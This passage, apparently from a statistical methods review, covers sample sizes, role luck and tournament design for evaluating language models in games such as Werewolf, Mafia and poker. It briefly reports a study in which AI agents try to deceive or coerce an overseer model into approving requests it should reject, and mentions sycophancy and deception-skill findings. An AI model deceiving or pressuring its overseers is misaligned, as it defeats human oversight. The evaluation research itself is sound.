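Votes and stated suspicions are less strongly correlated, and researchers have to estimate ρ from the data. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*) had groups of eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, and gave the copies a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the same private instructions but no discussion. Within a group, ρ ranged from −0.079 to 0.129, which gives a design effect of up to 1.91. With a design effect that high, eight agents give about as much information as four independent ones. These estimates are rough, since each condition had only five or eight groups. But Zheng and colleagues recommend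 counting each interacting group as one observation, which is safe whatever the true correlation.

Sometimes the player is a more important group than the game. Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, ran 37 six-player debates among people and language models. In their model of when players changed their minds, about 18% of the variation came from the individual player and only about 2% from the game. An analysis that allowed only for shared games would have missed most of the dependence among observations.

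Separate games can also be linked because they share a player or a starting deal. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compared how often cards played in Hanabi failed with the rate expected from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In the games between people and AI partners, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays. The researchers calculated intervals by resampling whole participants and also reported a result that weights every participant equally. In tournaments of language models, replaying a deal can link games in a similar way. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of hidden-role games, replays 30 starting games under different conditions and resamples the starting games, which keeps all replays of one game together.

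Repeated judgments of the same material add especially little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model gave as much information as one to two independent ratings, so asking a model ten times whether a player is lying is a poor substitute for more games. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no effect of clustering in human votes on chatbot answers, because people rarely voted on the same prompt. The small difference between the models limited those comparisons instead.

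Shared games cause a different mistake in head-to-head matches, where every win for model A is a loss for model B. If A wins 60 of 100 games, the 20-point gap between the two win rates has a standard error of 9.8 points and is only just significant. Researchers who treat the win rates as independent would calculate a standard error of 6.9 points, and the gap would appear decisive at 2.9 standard errors.

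### Three published power analyses

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested whether one AI agent could persuade, deceive or coerce another. In most of their environments, an agent tries to get an overseer to approve a request that the overseer should reject. They combined six influencing models with three target models. Before running the study, they used pilot results to simulate it and find the smallest effect each analysis could detect.

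The smallest detectable effect depends heavily on how much data an analysis pools. One analysis keeps only runs in which the agent tried the assigned tactic and followed its instructions, with 40 runs per scenario in each arm. For one pair of models in an environment with a single scenario, an effect must be at least 40 percentage points to be detected with 80% power. The minimum is 28 points with two scenarios and 22 with three. Using all 100 runs per scenario lowers the single-scenario minimum to 24 or 25 points. Pooling all pairs and the three oversight environments lowers the minimum to 2 or 3 points.

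The correction for multiple tests explains much of the 40-point limit. Smith and colleagues corrected for 216 comparisons, which raises the threshold to 3.68 standard errors. With the pilot's baseline approval rate of about 5%, the simple formula gives a minimum of 39 points, close to the simulated result, compared with 22 points without the correction. The study is well suited to its main question, since deception raised approval by 31 points across all runs in which the researchers assigned it. It provides much weaker evidence about which pairs of models differ, and the lack of a significant effect for one pair is little evidence that there is no effect.

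Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, asked how many times researchers should repeat a coding test. They ran AI agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. The success rate of an agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs, even though nothing about the agent had changed. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero did not remove the variation. Their formula has the same form as the one for win rates:

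n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/d)²

Here n is the number of full runs per agent and σ is the standard deviation between runs. At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36.

Nine runs of 500 problems each come to 4,500 attempts per agent, about half the 9,800 games in the table. Fewer attempts are needed because every run repeats the same problems, which removes the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. However, the result applies only to those 500 problems. Pairing games that start from the same deal can reduce the number of games needed by a similar amount.

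In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) studied a difference of differences in chess. They had the program Stockfish play 17,400 games to find out whether the best opening move depends on playing strength, with 290 games for each of 20 openings at each of three strength settings. The leading opening changed between settings, in two cases by a margin of one game, but their tests gave no reliable evidence that the openings' relative strength had changed.

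They calculated that a follow-up would need about 1,215 games per cell to detect an 8-point effect of this kind, or 2,060 at a stricter significance level of 0.5%. The formula for a difference between two leads gives the same figure at a win rate of 45%, which is roughly the rate in their games. The same calculation applies to a hidden-role tournament that tests whether a model's advantage depends on its side. With 290 games per cell, such a tournament could detect a difference of about 16 points.

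### When the formulas mislead

Finding the best of several models is harder than comparing two models chosen in advance. Flick and colleagues simulated ten openings whose true win rates had a standard deviation of 3 points. After 290 games each, the opening with the most wins was truly the best in 44% of simulations. Raising that to 80% took about 5,000 games per opening, or 10,000 if the standard deviation was 2 points. Even after 20,000 games each, the opening with the most wins was not the best in 7% to 15% of simulations, because the best two openings were sometimes almost equal. Far fewer games are enough to make a shortlist, since the best opening was among the top three in 78% of simulations after 290 games each.

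The formulas also depend on a guess about the size of the difference. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) needed only about 36 participants per group, even after a Bonferroni correction, because it assumed what psychologists call a large effect. For win rates near one half, that is a gap of about 40 percentage points. Flamino and colleagues planned for a medium effect and concluded that ten games of each type would be enough. Ten may be enough when a study collects many opinions per game, but when each game yields only a win or a loss, ten games per group can reliably detect only gaps of more than 50 percentage points.

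Taking the guess from an earlier result is also risky, especially if that result was noticed because it was extreme. In Flick and colleagues' first study, the opening move 1.d3 won 40.0% of its games, compared with 46.9% for the other nine White moves. In new games, the gap was only 2.6 points and no longer significant. A researcher who had planned for a 7-point gap would have played about one-seventh of the games needed to detect a 2.6-point gap.

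In some games, extra runs hardly help to rank the models. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compared language models in five strategic games. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, 20 random starting points were enough to reach 95% on the study's measure of correct decisions. Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among battlefields, required 200 because all the models spread their troops evenly. In some games, the models never differed significantly, even with every available run. If all models play the werewolf the same way, a researcher will learn more by changing the game than by running more of it.

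Very small samples can make a significant result impossible. Zheng and colleagues compared some conditions with three runs each. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so their two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference. The formulas rely on a normal approximation that fails with so few runs, and they give a margin of error of zero when an event never occurs in those runs. They also assume a fixed number of games, so researchers who keep checking the results and stop at the first significant one have more than a 5% risk of a false positive.

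Finally, for claims about models in general, the sample size is the number of models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* tested for a correlation across six models and obtained a 95% interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would have taken about 29 models. With 18 models, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso could reliably detect a trend of deception skill with release date only if the correlation were about 0.6 or higher. Playing more games would make each model's rating more precise but would not increase the sample size of 18.

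## Experiments on role, seat and speaking order

In a hidden-role game, a model's true win rate changes with its role, its seat and when it speaks, but the sample-size formulas treat that rate as one fixed number. Researchers can measure the effects of role, seat and speaking order by varying them while keeping the model the same, because differences in skill then can't explain the results.

### Changing the rules in self-play

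In their self-play test of Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared four sets of rules over 500 games each.

| Rules | Speaking and voting order | After a tied vote | Doctor may protect itself | Doctor may protect the same player every night | Village win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random player goes first | One tied player leaves, at random | Yes | Yes | 73.4% |
| No self-protection | Random player goes first | One tied player leaves, at random | No | Yes | 72.4% |
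| Fixed order | Same order every round | Nobody leaves | No | Yes | 60.6% |
| Balanced | First place rotates | Nobody leaves | No | No | 56.7% |

The intermediate results fit poorly with Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' explanation that the village had an advantage because the doctor could protect the seer every night. The village's win rate fell most, by 11.8 points (margin of error 5.8), while the doctor could still do this. The last step banned repeated protection, and the rate fell by 3.9 points (margin of error 6.1). The ban may therefore have had no effect, or the rotating order introduced in the same step may have helped the village and hidden the ban's effect.

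The 11.8-point fall followed two simultaneous changes, a fixed speaking and voting order and the new rule for ties. The tie rule is a plausible cause because a tied day vote used to remove one of the leading suspects, who may well have been a werewolf, and now the village loses that chance. Playing more games with both changes in place would not separate their effects. Researchers would have to change one rule at a time, and they would need about 2,450 games under each set of rules for 80% power to detect a 4-point effect. The combined test was enough for its original purpose of finding a fairer game.

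### Balance depends on who plays

The balance between the two sides in a game can depend on which model is playing. He et al. had each model play six-player Werewolf against itself, with two werewolves and, for most models, 60 deals. The werewolves won 37% of games (interval 26% to 49%) with GPT-5-mini and 90% (80% to 95%) with Gemma3-12B. In The Resistance, the spies' win rate ranged from 15% to 100% depending on the model.

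The village's 56.7% win rate with Gemini 3 Pro Preview is therefore weak evidence of how balanced the rules were for the other seven models in the Game Arena tournament. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that the win rate depends on the model and use self-play only to compare sets of rules. Even that comparison could change with another model, since a model that never has its doctor guard the seer would be unaffected by a rule against it.

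Win rates also depend on the opponents. In He and colleagues' tournament, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against the other models and 37% against copies of itself.

To find the advantage that comes from the rules alone, He and colleagues also had every player move at random. The two sides in The Resistance came out even, so any advantage there comes from how the models play. In Chameleon, one player does not know a secret word that the others share and has to blend in. Random play gave that player a lead of 200 Elo points, or a win rate of about 76%, and the win rate rose to between 90% and 100% with language models in every seat. Random play is a useful baseline for measuring each model's gap between sides, but it leaves out the value of information, since a seer who learns a werewolf's identity can't help the village if everyone votes at random.

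The instructions given to the players can also change how often each side wins. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, played 200 deals of nine-player Werewolf twice with the same DeepSeek model, once with and once without giving the agents a running estimate of each player's likely role. The village won 39.0% of games with the estimates and 20.5% without them. The reason is unclear, because the village also did better when only the werewolves received the estimates, winning 31.3% of 150 games.

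Competition data are harder to interpret because different agents fill the seats. *MINDGAMES* defines an agent's role advantage as its win rate in one role minus its average over all roles, with each role counting equally. In Codenames, a word game for two teams of two, these advantages centred on zero. In the six-player Mafia game, agents did better than their own average as mafia and worse as detective, doctor or villager. The measure splits the gap between the sides unevenly because three of the four roles are on the village side. If an agent won 60% of its games as mafia and 40% in each village role, its average would be 45%, so its advantage would be 15 points as mafia and −5 points in each village role.

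The organisers conclude that the mafia role has an inherent advantage. The evidence that mafia wins more often is convincing, but the rules are not the only possible cause. One team's agent won 16% of its village games before a redesign and 60% after it, while its mafia win rate stayed between 88% and 96%. Much of the agent's original gap between roles came from poor village play, which the team improved without any change to the rules.

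### How much of a result is role luck

Suppose that all players are equally skilled and the village wins a share p of games. A model then wins with probability p on the village side and 1 − p as a werewolf. If it draws werewolf in a share w of its games, its expected win rate is

w(1 − p) + (1 − w)p

Under the standard rules, p is 0.734. A model that draws werewolf in the usual 25% of games should win 61.7% of all its games. If it draws werewolf in 35% of games, its expected win rate falls almost 5 points, to 57.0%, with no change in skill. Under the balanced rules, the same unlucky draw lowers the expected win rate by only 1.3 points.

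Such a draw is much more likely in a small tournament than in a large one. A model has about a 21% chance of being a werewolf in at least seven of 20 games, but less than a 2% chance of being one in at least 35 of 100 games.

The variance of a single result splits into two parts:

variance = w(1 − w)(2p − 1)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the variance due to role, which grows with the gap between the two sides' win rates, 2p − 1. The second is the variance that remains among games in the same role. Under the standard rules, the terms are 0.041 and 0.195, so role luck accounts for about 17% of the total variance. Under the balanced rules, they are 0.003 and 0.246, so it accounts for about 1%.

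Applying the formula to the other self-play experiments gives very different shares.

| Experiment | Share of werewolf seats | Village win rate | Variance due to role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, standard rules | 1/4 | 73.4% | 17% |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, balanced rules | 1/4 | 56.7% | 1% |
| He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 1/3 | 63% | 6% |
| He and colleagues, Gemma3-12B | 1/3 | 10% | 61% |
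| Gao and colleagues, no role estimates | 1/3 | 20.5% | 32% |
| Gao and colleagues, with role estimates | 1/3 | 39.0% | 4% |

Balancing roles, by giving every model the same share of werewolf games, removes the first term but doesn't change the second. Under the standard rules, it would lower the margin of error after 100 games from 9.5 to 8.7 points, making 100 games with balanced roles as informative as about 121 with random roles. Under the balanced rules, they would be as informative as about 101. The gain is large only when one side nearly always wins. With Gemma3-12B in every seat, for example, 100 games with balanced roles would be as informative as about 258 with random roles.

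Researchers can also get most of this saving after the tournament by calculating a model's win rate separately for each side and combining the two with fixed weights, such as 25% and 75%, regardless of which roles the model drew. This works as long as the model has played a reasonable number of games on both sides.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rate models separately by role, partly because raw win rates mix skill with luck in role assignment. This is a serious concern in a small tournament. But when a model fills about one seat per game over 31,472 games, its share of werewolf games typically differs from 25% by only a quarter of a percentage point. Under the balanced rules, that changes its win rate by about 0.03 percentage points. At that scale, separate ratings are not needed to correct for this luck, though they can still show which roles a model plays well.

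Werewolf has four roles, but the calculation involves only two sides because the seer, the doctor and the villagers win or lose together. Equally skilled players therefore have the same chance of winning in any of these three roles. But a poor model that often draws the influential role of seer will reduce its side's chance of winning more than it would as an ordinary villager, and balancing only the sides won't correct for that.

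### Speaking order, names and seats

In the one-day Mafia game of Costa and Vicente, the three players speak in random order over two rounds before they vote. Different models play the roles, but the random order spreads any differences in skill evenly across speaking positions. When speaking last, detectives gained 7.1 points over their average in all games, mafiosos gained 6.0 points over theirs, and villagers gained nothing.

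That average already includes the third of games in which the player spoke last. A detective's win rate was about 10.7 percentage points higher when speaking last than when speaking earlier, and a mafioso's was about 9.1 points higher. The town won 71.7% of games when the detective spoke last, 63.6% when the villager did and 58.6% when the mafioso did. One likely reason is that nobody can answer the last speaker before the vote. Speaking last is of little use to the villager, who has no secret to reveal or hide.

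Despite this range, speaking order accounts for only about 1% of the variance in Costa and Vicente's results. Randomizing the order therefore adds little noise to a ranking, but a fixed order could bias it.

The last word may be less valuable in longer games, because an accused player usually gets another chance to reply when there are eight speakers and several days of debate. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rotate the first speaker each day to remove positional bias. But in a game that lasts three or four days, only three or four of the eight seats get the last word, so models also need to be assigned seats at random.

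Names have a smaller effect. Across Costa and Vicente's 14,000 games, players called Bob won 56.0%, Alice 55.6%, Charlie 54.2% and Diana 53.8%. They calculate a standard error of 0.68 points for the 2.2-point gap between Bob and Diana, treating the two win rates as independent. But Bob and Diana often played in the same game, more often as opponents than as teammates, and allowing for this raises the standard error to about 0.76. The gap is then 2.9 standard errors, still above the Bonferroni threshold of 2.64 for six pairs of names. Costa and Vicente also report a mild gender bias, but the evidence for it is much weaker because the 0.4-point gap between male and female names is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5.

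He and colleagues checked whether seats affect their rankings. They shuffled the seats in every game, then fitted separate ratings to results from the first and second halves of the player list. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. This is about as high as the data allow, since rankings fitted to two random halves of the same tournament would correlate at about 0.94. Seats therefore seem to have little effect on which models rank higher.

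This check can't show whether late seats are better than early ones. If every model gained 50 Elo points by sitting late, the two rankings would still be identical. The result is therefore compatible with the large advantage for the last speaker that Costa and Vicente reported. The check also pools 18 competitive games, including several in which the players never speak, so an effect in Werewolf alone could easily go unnoticed.

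### Failed replies and default moves

Language models sometimes time out or send a reply that the game program can't read. The program then needs a substitute move, and the choice of move can favour one side. Doerschuk-Tiberi et al. make a model forfeit its turn after repeated failures. He et al. treat an unreadable reply as no action. Costa and Vicente replace an unreadable vote with a random one.

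A random vote hurts the town more than the mafia. Suppose the detective votes against the mafioso, the mafioso votes against the detective, and the villager votes against the mafioso 64.6% of the time, which is the town's average win rate. If the program replaces the detective's vote with a random one, half of those votes will go against the villager, and the town's best possible result is then a three-way tie, which the program breaks at random. The town's win rate falls by 21.5 points, to 43.1%. Replacing the mafioso's vote lowers the mafia's win rate by only 5.9 points. If both players failed to produce a readable vote 10% of the time, the town would lose about 2.2 points from the detective's failures and gain only 0.6 from the mafioso's.

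Gao and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in nine-player Werewolf. The witch, a village role, can save or poison a player at night. If her reply fails, the program may skip her action, which deprives the village of its benefit. If one werewolf's reply fails, the other werewolves can still choose a victim. The werewolves could therefore look more skilled when a busy server causes more replies to fail.

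Their own games contain almost no failures of this kind. In the 200 games with role estimates, the program had to substitute a move in 28 of 11,724 decisions, or 0.24%. They then ran 100 more games with 32 running at once instead of 4, and the model's error rate stayed at zero. The village won 30.0% of these games, compared with 39.0% before, but this 9-point drop has a margin of error of about 11 points. The danger exists in principle, but these experiments did not trigger it or measure its size.

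Failures were far more common in *MINDGAMES*. Detectives and doctors made most of the invalid moves in the top agents' Mafia games, and the program silently corrected these moves. Only the village has these roles, so some of the mafia's apparent role advantage may come from village agents that could not follow the rules for their special powers. The released records also omit players who died before they could act, most of whom were ordinary villagers. When a villager dies first, the village still has both its detective and its doctor. If the organisers calculated win rates from the same records, they undercounted villagers in games where the village had a good start.

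Failure rates also differ between models, which turns a bias between sides into a bias between models. In He and colleagues' tournament, the program could not use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's replies as written and 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's. Most of the problems came from a card-trading game, and without it the range was 0.05% to 5.9%. He and colleagues replay a game if a request to the provider fails, but they count an unreadable reply against the model that wrote it. This penalty is fair if the ranking is meant to predict how well a model works as an agent, but it mixes formatting errors into a score for deception or detection.

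Default moves can make a model look unskilled. In Costa and Vicente's game, if all of a villager's votes were unreadable, the program would choose at random between two suspects, so the villager would still vote correctly half the time. Claude Sonnet 4's 50.6% is close to that. A model could get such a score because it can't tell who is lying or because it never follows the instruction to put the name first in its reply. To find out which, researchers have to count the votes that the program cast.

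## Tournament designs that need fewer games

The sample-size formulas assume that games are independent and equally informative, and that the number of games is fixed in advance. Researchers can often use fewer games by reducing some of the effect of luck, choosing line-ups that better reveal differences in skill, or stopping once the result is clear. Most of these methods come from poker and chess, and some are much less effective in games that players win by talking.

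### Mirrored games

Suppose models A and B play a deal of Werewolf with A as the werewolves, then replay it with the sides swapped. If the deal favours the werewolves, each model benefits from it once. A's lead over the two games depends only on how much better the werewolves do when A plays them than when B does.

If each result has variance s² and the two results have correlation r, the average difference over n pairs of games has the variance

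2s²(1 − r)/n

The variance would be 2s²/n with two unrelated deals, so mirroring reduces the number of games needed by a fraction r. It halves the number when r is 0.5 and saves no games when r is zero.

The correlation, r, comes from differences between deals, and it is small unless those differences are large. If equally skilled werewolves win 70% of the time on half the deals and 30% on the other half, r is only 0.16, because most of the luck arises during play.

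The cards matter a great deal in poker, and mirrored play has long been used there under the name duplicate poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffled the decks in advance and had each pair of models play every sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards in between. Each pair played 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 20,000 hands. The researchers report that the method reduces variance significantly but give no figure. The models remembered earlier hands in a sequence, so their play diverged as they formed different impressions of each other. The independent unit is therefore the sequence, and 20,000 hands amount to only 100 mirrored pairs of sequences.

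Chess-engine testers have measured the saving in matches that start from a set of opening positions, each played twice with colours reversed. *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Michel, 2019) found a correlation of about −0.15 between an engine's two scores (an r of 0.15 in the formula above), since an opening that helps it as White hurts it as Black. Kai Laskos, a tester in the same discussion, measured savings of 12% and 17% under other conditions, and 9% with openings chosen to be especially even. In the forum thread *Properties of unbalanced openings using Bayeselo model*, a developer hoped to halve the number of games by using deliberately uneven openings, which would require a much higher r.

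Testers get this saving only if they analyse each pair as one observation. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a system that gives each pair one of five scores, from two losses to two wins, and attributes a substantial saving to this scoring. In a hidden-role game without draws, a pair has three possible scores. A bootstrap should likewise redraw whole pairs, because redrawing the two games separately would make the confidence intervals too wide.

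Laskos also had the program Stockfish play an identical copy of itself with a fixed amount of search per move, and the two games of each pair cancelled exactly. Language models' play is rarely so repeatable. In a study by He and colleagues, replaying Survivor, a six-player game of alliances and votes, with the same models in the same seats changed the winner in 73% of deals, compared with the 83% expected if winners were drawn at random. Even some of that difference must come from strong models winning more often whatever the deal.

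Survivor is an extreme case. It has no cards or secret roles, so a replay fixes little besides the seating. A deal of Werewolf doesn't fix much more, because when one model fills each side, the deal determines only which names and seats get which roles. In Costa and Vicente's one-day Mafia game, speaking order explained about 1% of the variance, so replaying the same order would give an r of about 0.01.

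Another experiment by He and colleagues allows a rough estimate of r for longer hidden-role games. GPT-5-mini played 60 deals each of Werewolf, Spyfall and The Resistance, with and without written strategy advice for one side. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole deals. In five of the comparisons between play with and without advice, the intervals are between 0% and 11% narrower than independent games would give, which suggests an r between 0 and about 0.2. The correlation would probably be lower between two different models than between two copies of GPT-5-mini.

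Mirroring is still worth using because it needs no extra games and gives both models each side equally often. On Clocktower Radio, where the good side has won 60% of games, this balance alone removes about 4% of the variance. Researchers should plan as if r were zero unless they have measured it. Estimating r to within 0.1 takes about 400 pairs.

### Correcting results for luck

Poker researchers have reduced the number of games needed far more by measuring luck and subtracting its effect. A player dealt strong cards should win more than average, so an analyst can deduct something from that player's winnings, and add something for a player dealt weak cards. Statisticians call this measure of luck a control variate. Its average must be known so that the adjustments cancel out over many games. With the best weighting, the variance is multiplied by 1 minus the square of the correlation between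 luck and result. A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the number of games needed by about half, and a correlation of 0.95 cuts it to about a tenth.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extended this method from the cards to the players' own random choices. It needs the probabilities of the possible cards or actions at a given point and a rough estimate of the position's value after each. The correction is the average of these values, weighted by probability, minus the value after the card or action that occurred.

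For example, suppose the next card has a 20% chance of making a hand worth 10 chips and otherwise leaves it worth nothing. The average value is 2 chips. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 8 chips from the player's result, and if it doesn't, AIVAT adds 2. These corrections average zero, because 0.2 × 8 equals 0.8 × 2. They would also average zero if the estimate of 10 chips were wrong, so bad estimates reduce the number of games saved but don't bias the result.

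In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 chips per hand to 8.10, so the same precision required about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it only to 21.29, saving about a third of the hands. Most of the gain therefore depended on knowing how a player chooses its actions.

Language models don't provide those probabilities, but their opponent can. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had 14 language models play 5,000 hands each against the same poker program and corrected the results with AIVAT. It reports that the correction cut the number of hands needed tenfold, which matters because the 14 runs cost $5,208. *PokerSkill* (2026) puts the reduction on the same platform at about 30 times, even compared with duplicate poker. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports that variance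 fell by a factor of 24 to 86 across 15 language-model agents, with a median of 54.

Small differences are still hard to detect. In Provost and colleagues' results, GPT-5.3 lost 16.0 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of stakes) and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, each at its highest reasoning setting. The error terms were 3.0 and 3.7, so the order of the two models could easily be due to chance.

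Researchers also have to set the value estimates before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction*, deliberately broke this rule with 10,000 recorded hands. After they tuned the estimates to minimise the variance, all 14 players seemed to have won more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning the estimates differently, they could make the same player appear to be a winner or a loser, with high statistical significance either way.

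Talking games have few chance events with known probabilities. In Werewolf, these are the deal, the speaking order and perhaps a random tie-break. Correcting for them would save few more games than balancing the roles does. Much of the luck comes from what the models happen to say, and nobody can list the probability of every possible speech.

Researchers could sample speeches instead. Each time a model speaks, they would have it write ten more speeches from the same prompt and hide these from the other players. A value function would estimate how likely the model's side would be to win after each of the eleven speeches. The correction would be the average estimate for the ten unused speeches minus the estimate for the one used. All eleven come from the same distribution, so the correction averages zero. It would remove the luck of producing an unusually good speech but preserve the model's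 general skill at speaking.

The value function could be a statistical model fitted to earlier games, using who is alive, who has claimed which role and whom each player suspects. It could also be a language model that reads the transcript. Either would have to predict the winner well, since a poor estimate could add more noise than it removes. The extra speeches also cost money. If the correction halves the number of games but more than doubles the price of each, the total cost rises. Starting with votes would cost less, because there are only a few options to evaluate.

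### One seat or the whole side

Which models play together in each game can affect the number of games needed far more than mirroring does. Suppose each player adds a fixed amount to its side's log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the side's win rate. Replacing one of six villagers with a better model then changes the log-odds by one-sixth as much as replacing all six. The number of games needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting the effect of one replacement takes about 36 times as many games.

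Suppose six copies of model B win 50% of their village games and six copies of model A win 65% against the same werewolves. Detecting that gap takes about 170 games per model. A village with one copy of A and five copies of B would win about 52.6%, and detecting its gap from the all-B village takes about 5,900 games per model.

A mixed table recovers part of this loss because each game provides evidence about several models. If researchers fill each village seat independently at random and estimate all the models' contributions together, the whole tournament needs about 6 times as many games, rather than 36 times. That is still a large increase, and it helps explain why 31,472 games on Game Arena did not separate models with neighbouring ranks.

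The factor of 36 depends on the assumptions that seats have equal effects and that those effects are additive, and neither is exactly true. A model's skill shows more clearly in games where it draws an influential role such as the seer. Copies of a model may also help or hurt one another in ways that adding up their individual skills does not account for.

He and colleagues give an example from Insider, a game in which players ask questions to find a secret word and then try to identify the player who knew it all along. Teams of Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to name the word. One player then accused the insider, and the other copies of the model repeated the accusation word for word. These teams caught the insider in 76% of the games in which someone found the word, compared with 26% for teams of GPT-5-mini. A single Qwen3-1.7B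 playing with other models could not count on them to repeat its accusation.

Testing a team of copies therefore measures something different from testing one model among strangers. It suits a concern about many instances of one system working together. If the concern is a single deceptive agent among strangers, a mixed table is the better test, even though it needs more games.

In an intermediate design, three copies of the tested model play with three villagers from a fixed set of other models. The signal is half as strong as with six copies, so the comparison takes about 4 times as many games, but the tested model still has to work with unfamiliar teammates.

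### Stopping when the answer is clear

Playing a fixed number of games wastes money when one model is much stronger, because fewer games would have been enough to show it. But checking the results after every game with an ordinary test, and stopping as soon as the difference is significant, raises the risk of a false positive above the test's 5%, which applies only to a single check. With two equally good models, checking halfway and at the end raises the risk to about 8%. Five evenly spaced checks raise it to 14%, and ten to 19%.

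Li and colleagues simulated the worst case with poker results adjusted so that the true effect was zero. In each of 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries, they checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th and stopped at the first one that excluded zero. They found a false effect in 61% of entries, and half of those appeared within 59 hands.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks by demanding stronger evidence at each one. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses about a win rate. Suppose that one says A wins 50% of its games against B and the other says 60%. The researcher keeps a running total that starts at zero:

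after a win, add ln(0.60/0.50) = 0.182

after a loss, add ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.223

The researcher declares A stronger if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and stops without declaring A stronger if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). α is the accepted risk of a false positive, and β is the accepted risk of missing a true 60% win rate. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the limits are 2.77 and −1.56. Sixteen straight wins or seven straight losses would end the test.

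A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 153 games. (This is fewer than the 196 in the earlier calculation because the test looks only for an advantage to A.) The SPRT needs fewer on average, whatever the true win rate:

| A's true win rate | Average number of games | Chance of declaring A stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66 | 5% |
| 55% | 106 | 36% |
| 60% | 95 | 80% |
| 70% | 45 | 99% |

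Blood on the Clocktower games cost up to $52 each on average in Patel's study, so stopping after 95 games instead of 153 would save up to $3,000 per pair of models. An individual test can still run well past 153 games, so researchers need to budget for that or set an upper limit in advance. A typical command in the online guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* tests whether a new chess engine is 0 or 5 Elo points stronger than the old one, with both error rates at 5% and a limit of 15,000 rounds. Stockfish uses a generalised version of this test that works with the scores of game pairs, which combines mirroring with early stopping.

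The win rate when a test stops tends to exaggerate the difference, because a lucky streak can end the test. Stockfish's testers therefore use a separate formula to estimate the Elo difference afterwards.

When the size of the difference matters as much as its direction, researchers can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to contain the true value at every check. At the sample size it is tuned for, the version that Li and colleagues prefer is about 55% wider than an ordinary interval, so it needs 2.4 times as many games to reach the same width. It is also approximate, with false positives in 10.4% of their simulated entries instead of 5%. They report that AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed for a set precision by a median factor of 74. Both sides of that comparison used the same kind of sequence, so the saving came from removing luck, and the stopping rule made it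 safe to stop once the results reached that precision.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for comparing several agents at once. The test runs every agent a few times, checks whether the differences are larger than random reshuffling of the scores would produce, and runs another batch only for comparisons that are still undecided. Its thresholds account for the repeated checks and the number of agents. In one simulated robot task, five runs each were enough to separate the learning algorithms SAC and PPO. In another, the test found no difference between them after all 30 permitted runs. Mathieu and colleagues describe the two as performing equally there, but that result is weak evidence of equality.

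Testing in batches suits language models because researchers usually run many games in parallel. But batches of five are too small when each game is scored only as a win or a loss. With five games per model, even an ordinary two-sided reshuffling test could reach significance at the 5% level only if one model won at least four more games than the other.

### Spending games on close pairs

In most tournaments, every pair of models plays the same number of games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did this for chess and poker, and they acknowledge that it wastes games on lopsided matches while closely matched models need more. As future work, they propose an adaptive scheduler that would start with a few games for every pair, then give more games to the pairs whose order is least certain.

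Lopsided matches are also wasteful because each game gives less information about the rating gap. That information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger model's win rate. When one model wins 92% of games, each game gives about 30% as much information as a game between evenly matched models.

Suppose eight models are well separated except for two neighbours, which are 35 Elo points apart. Those two need about 785 games against each other. A schedule that gives the same number of games to all 28 pairs would take about 5,500 games to reach the same precision, even if the ratings also use indirect evidence from shared opponents. An adaptive schedule could give 785 games to the close pair and 49 to each of the other six pairs of neighbours, about 1,100 in total, plus the first round that identifies the close pair. When all the gaps are small and about equal, however, adaptive scheduling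 saves almost nothing, because results against every opponent help place a model.

Adaptive scheduling is also a form of peeking, because it uses early results to choose later games. If a lucky start makes two equal models look far apart, the scheduler will stop pairing them and the error will go uncorrected. A sequential test, corrected for the number of pairs, can control that risk. Researchers should also keep a minimum number of games for every pair, since a schedule that concentrates on neighbours in the ranking could fail to reveal that a low-ranked model regularly beats the leader.

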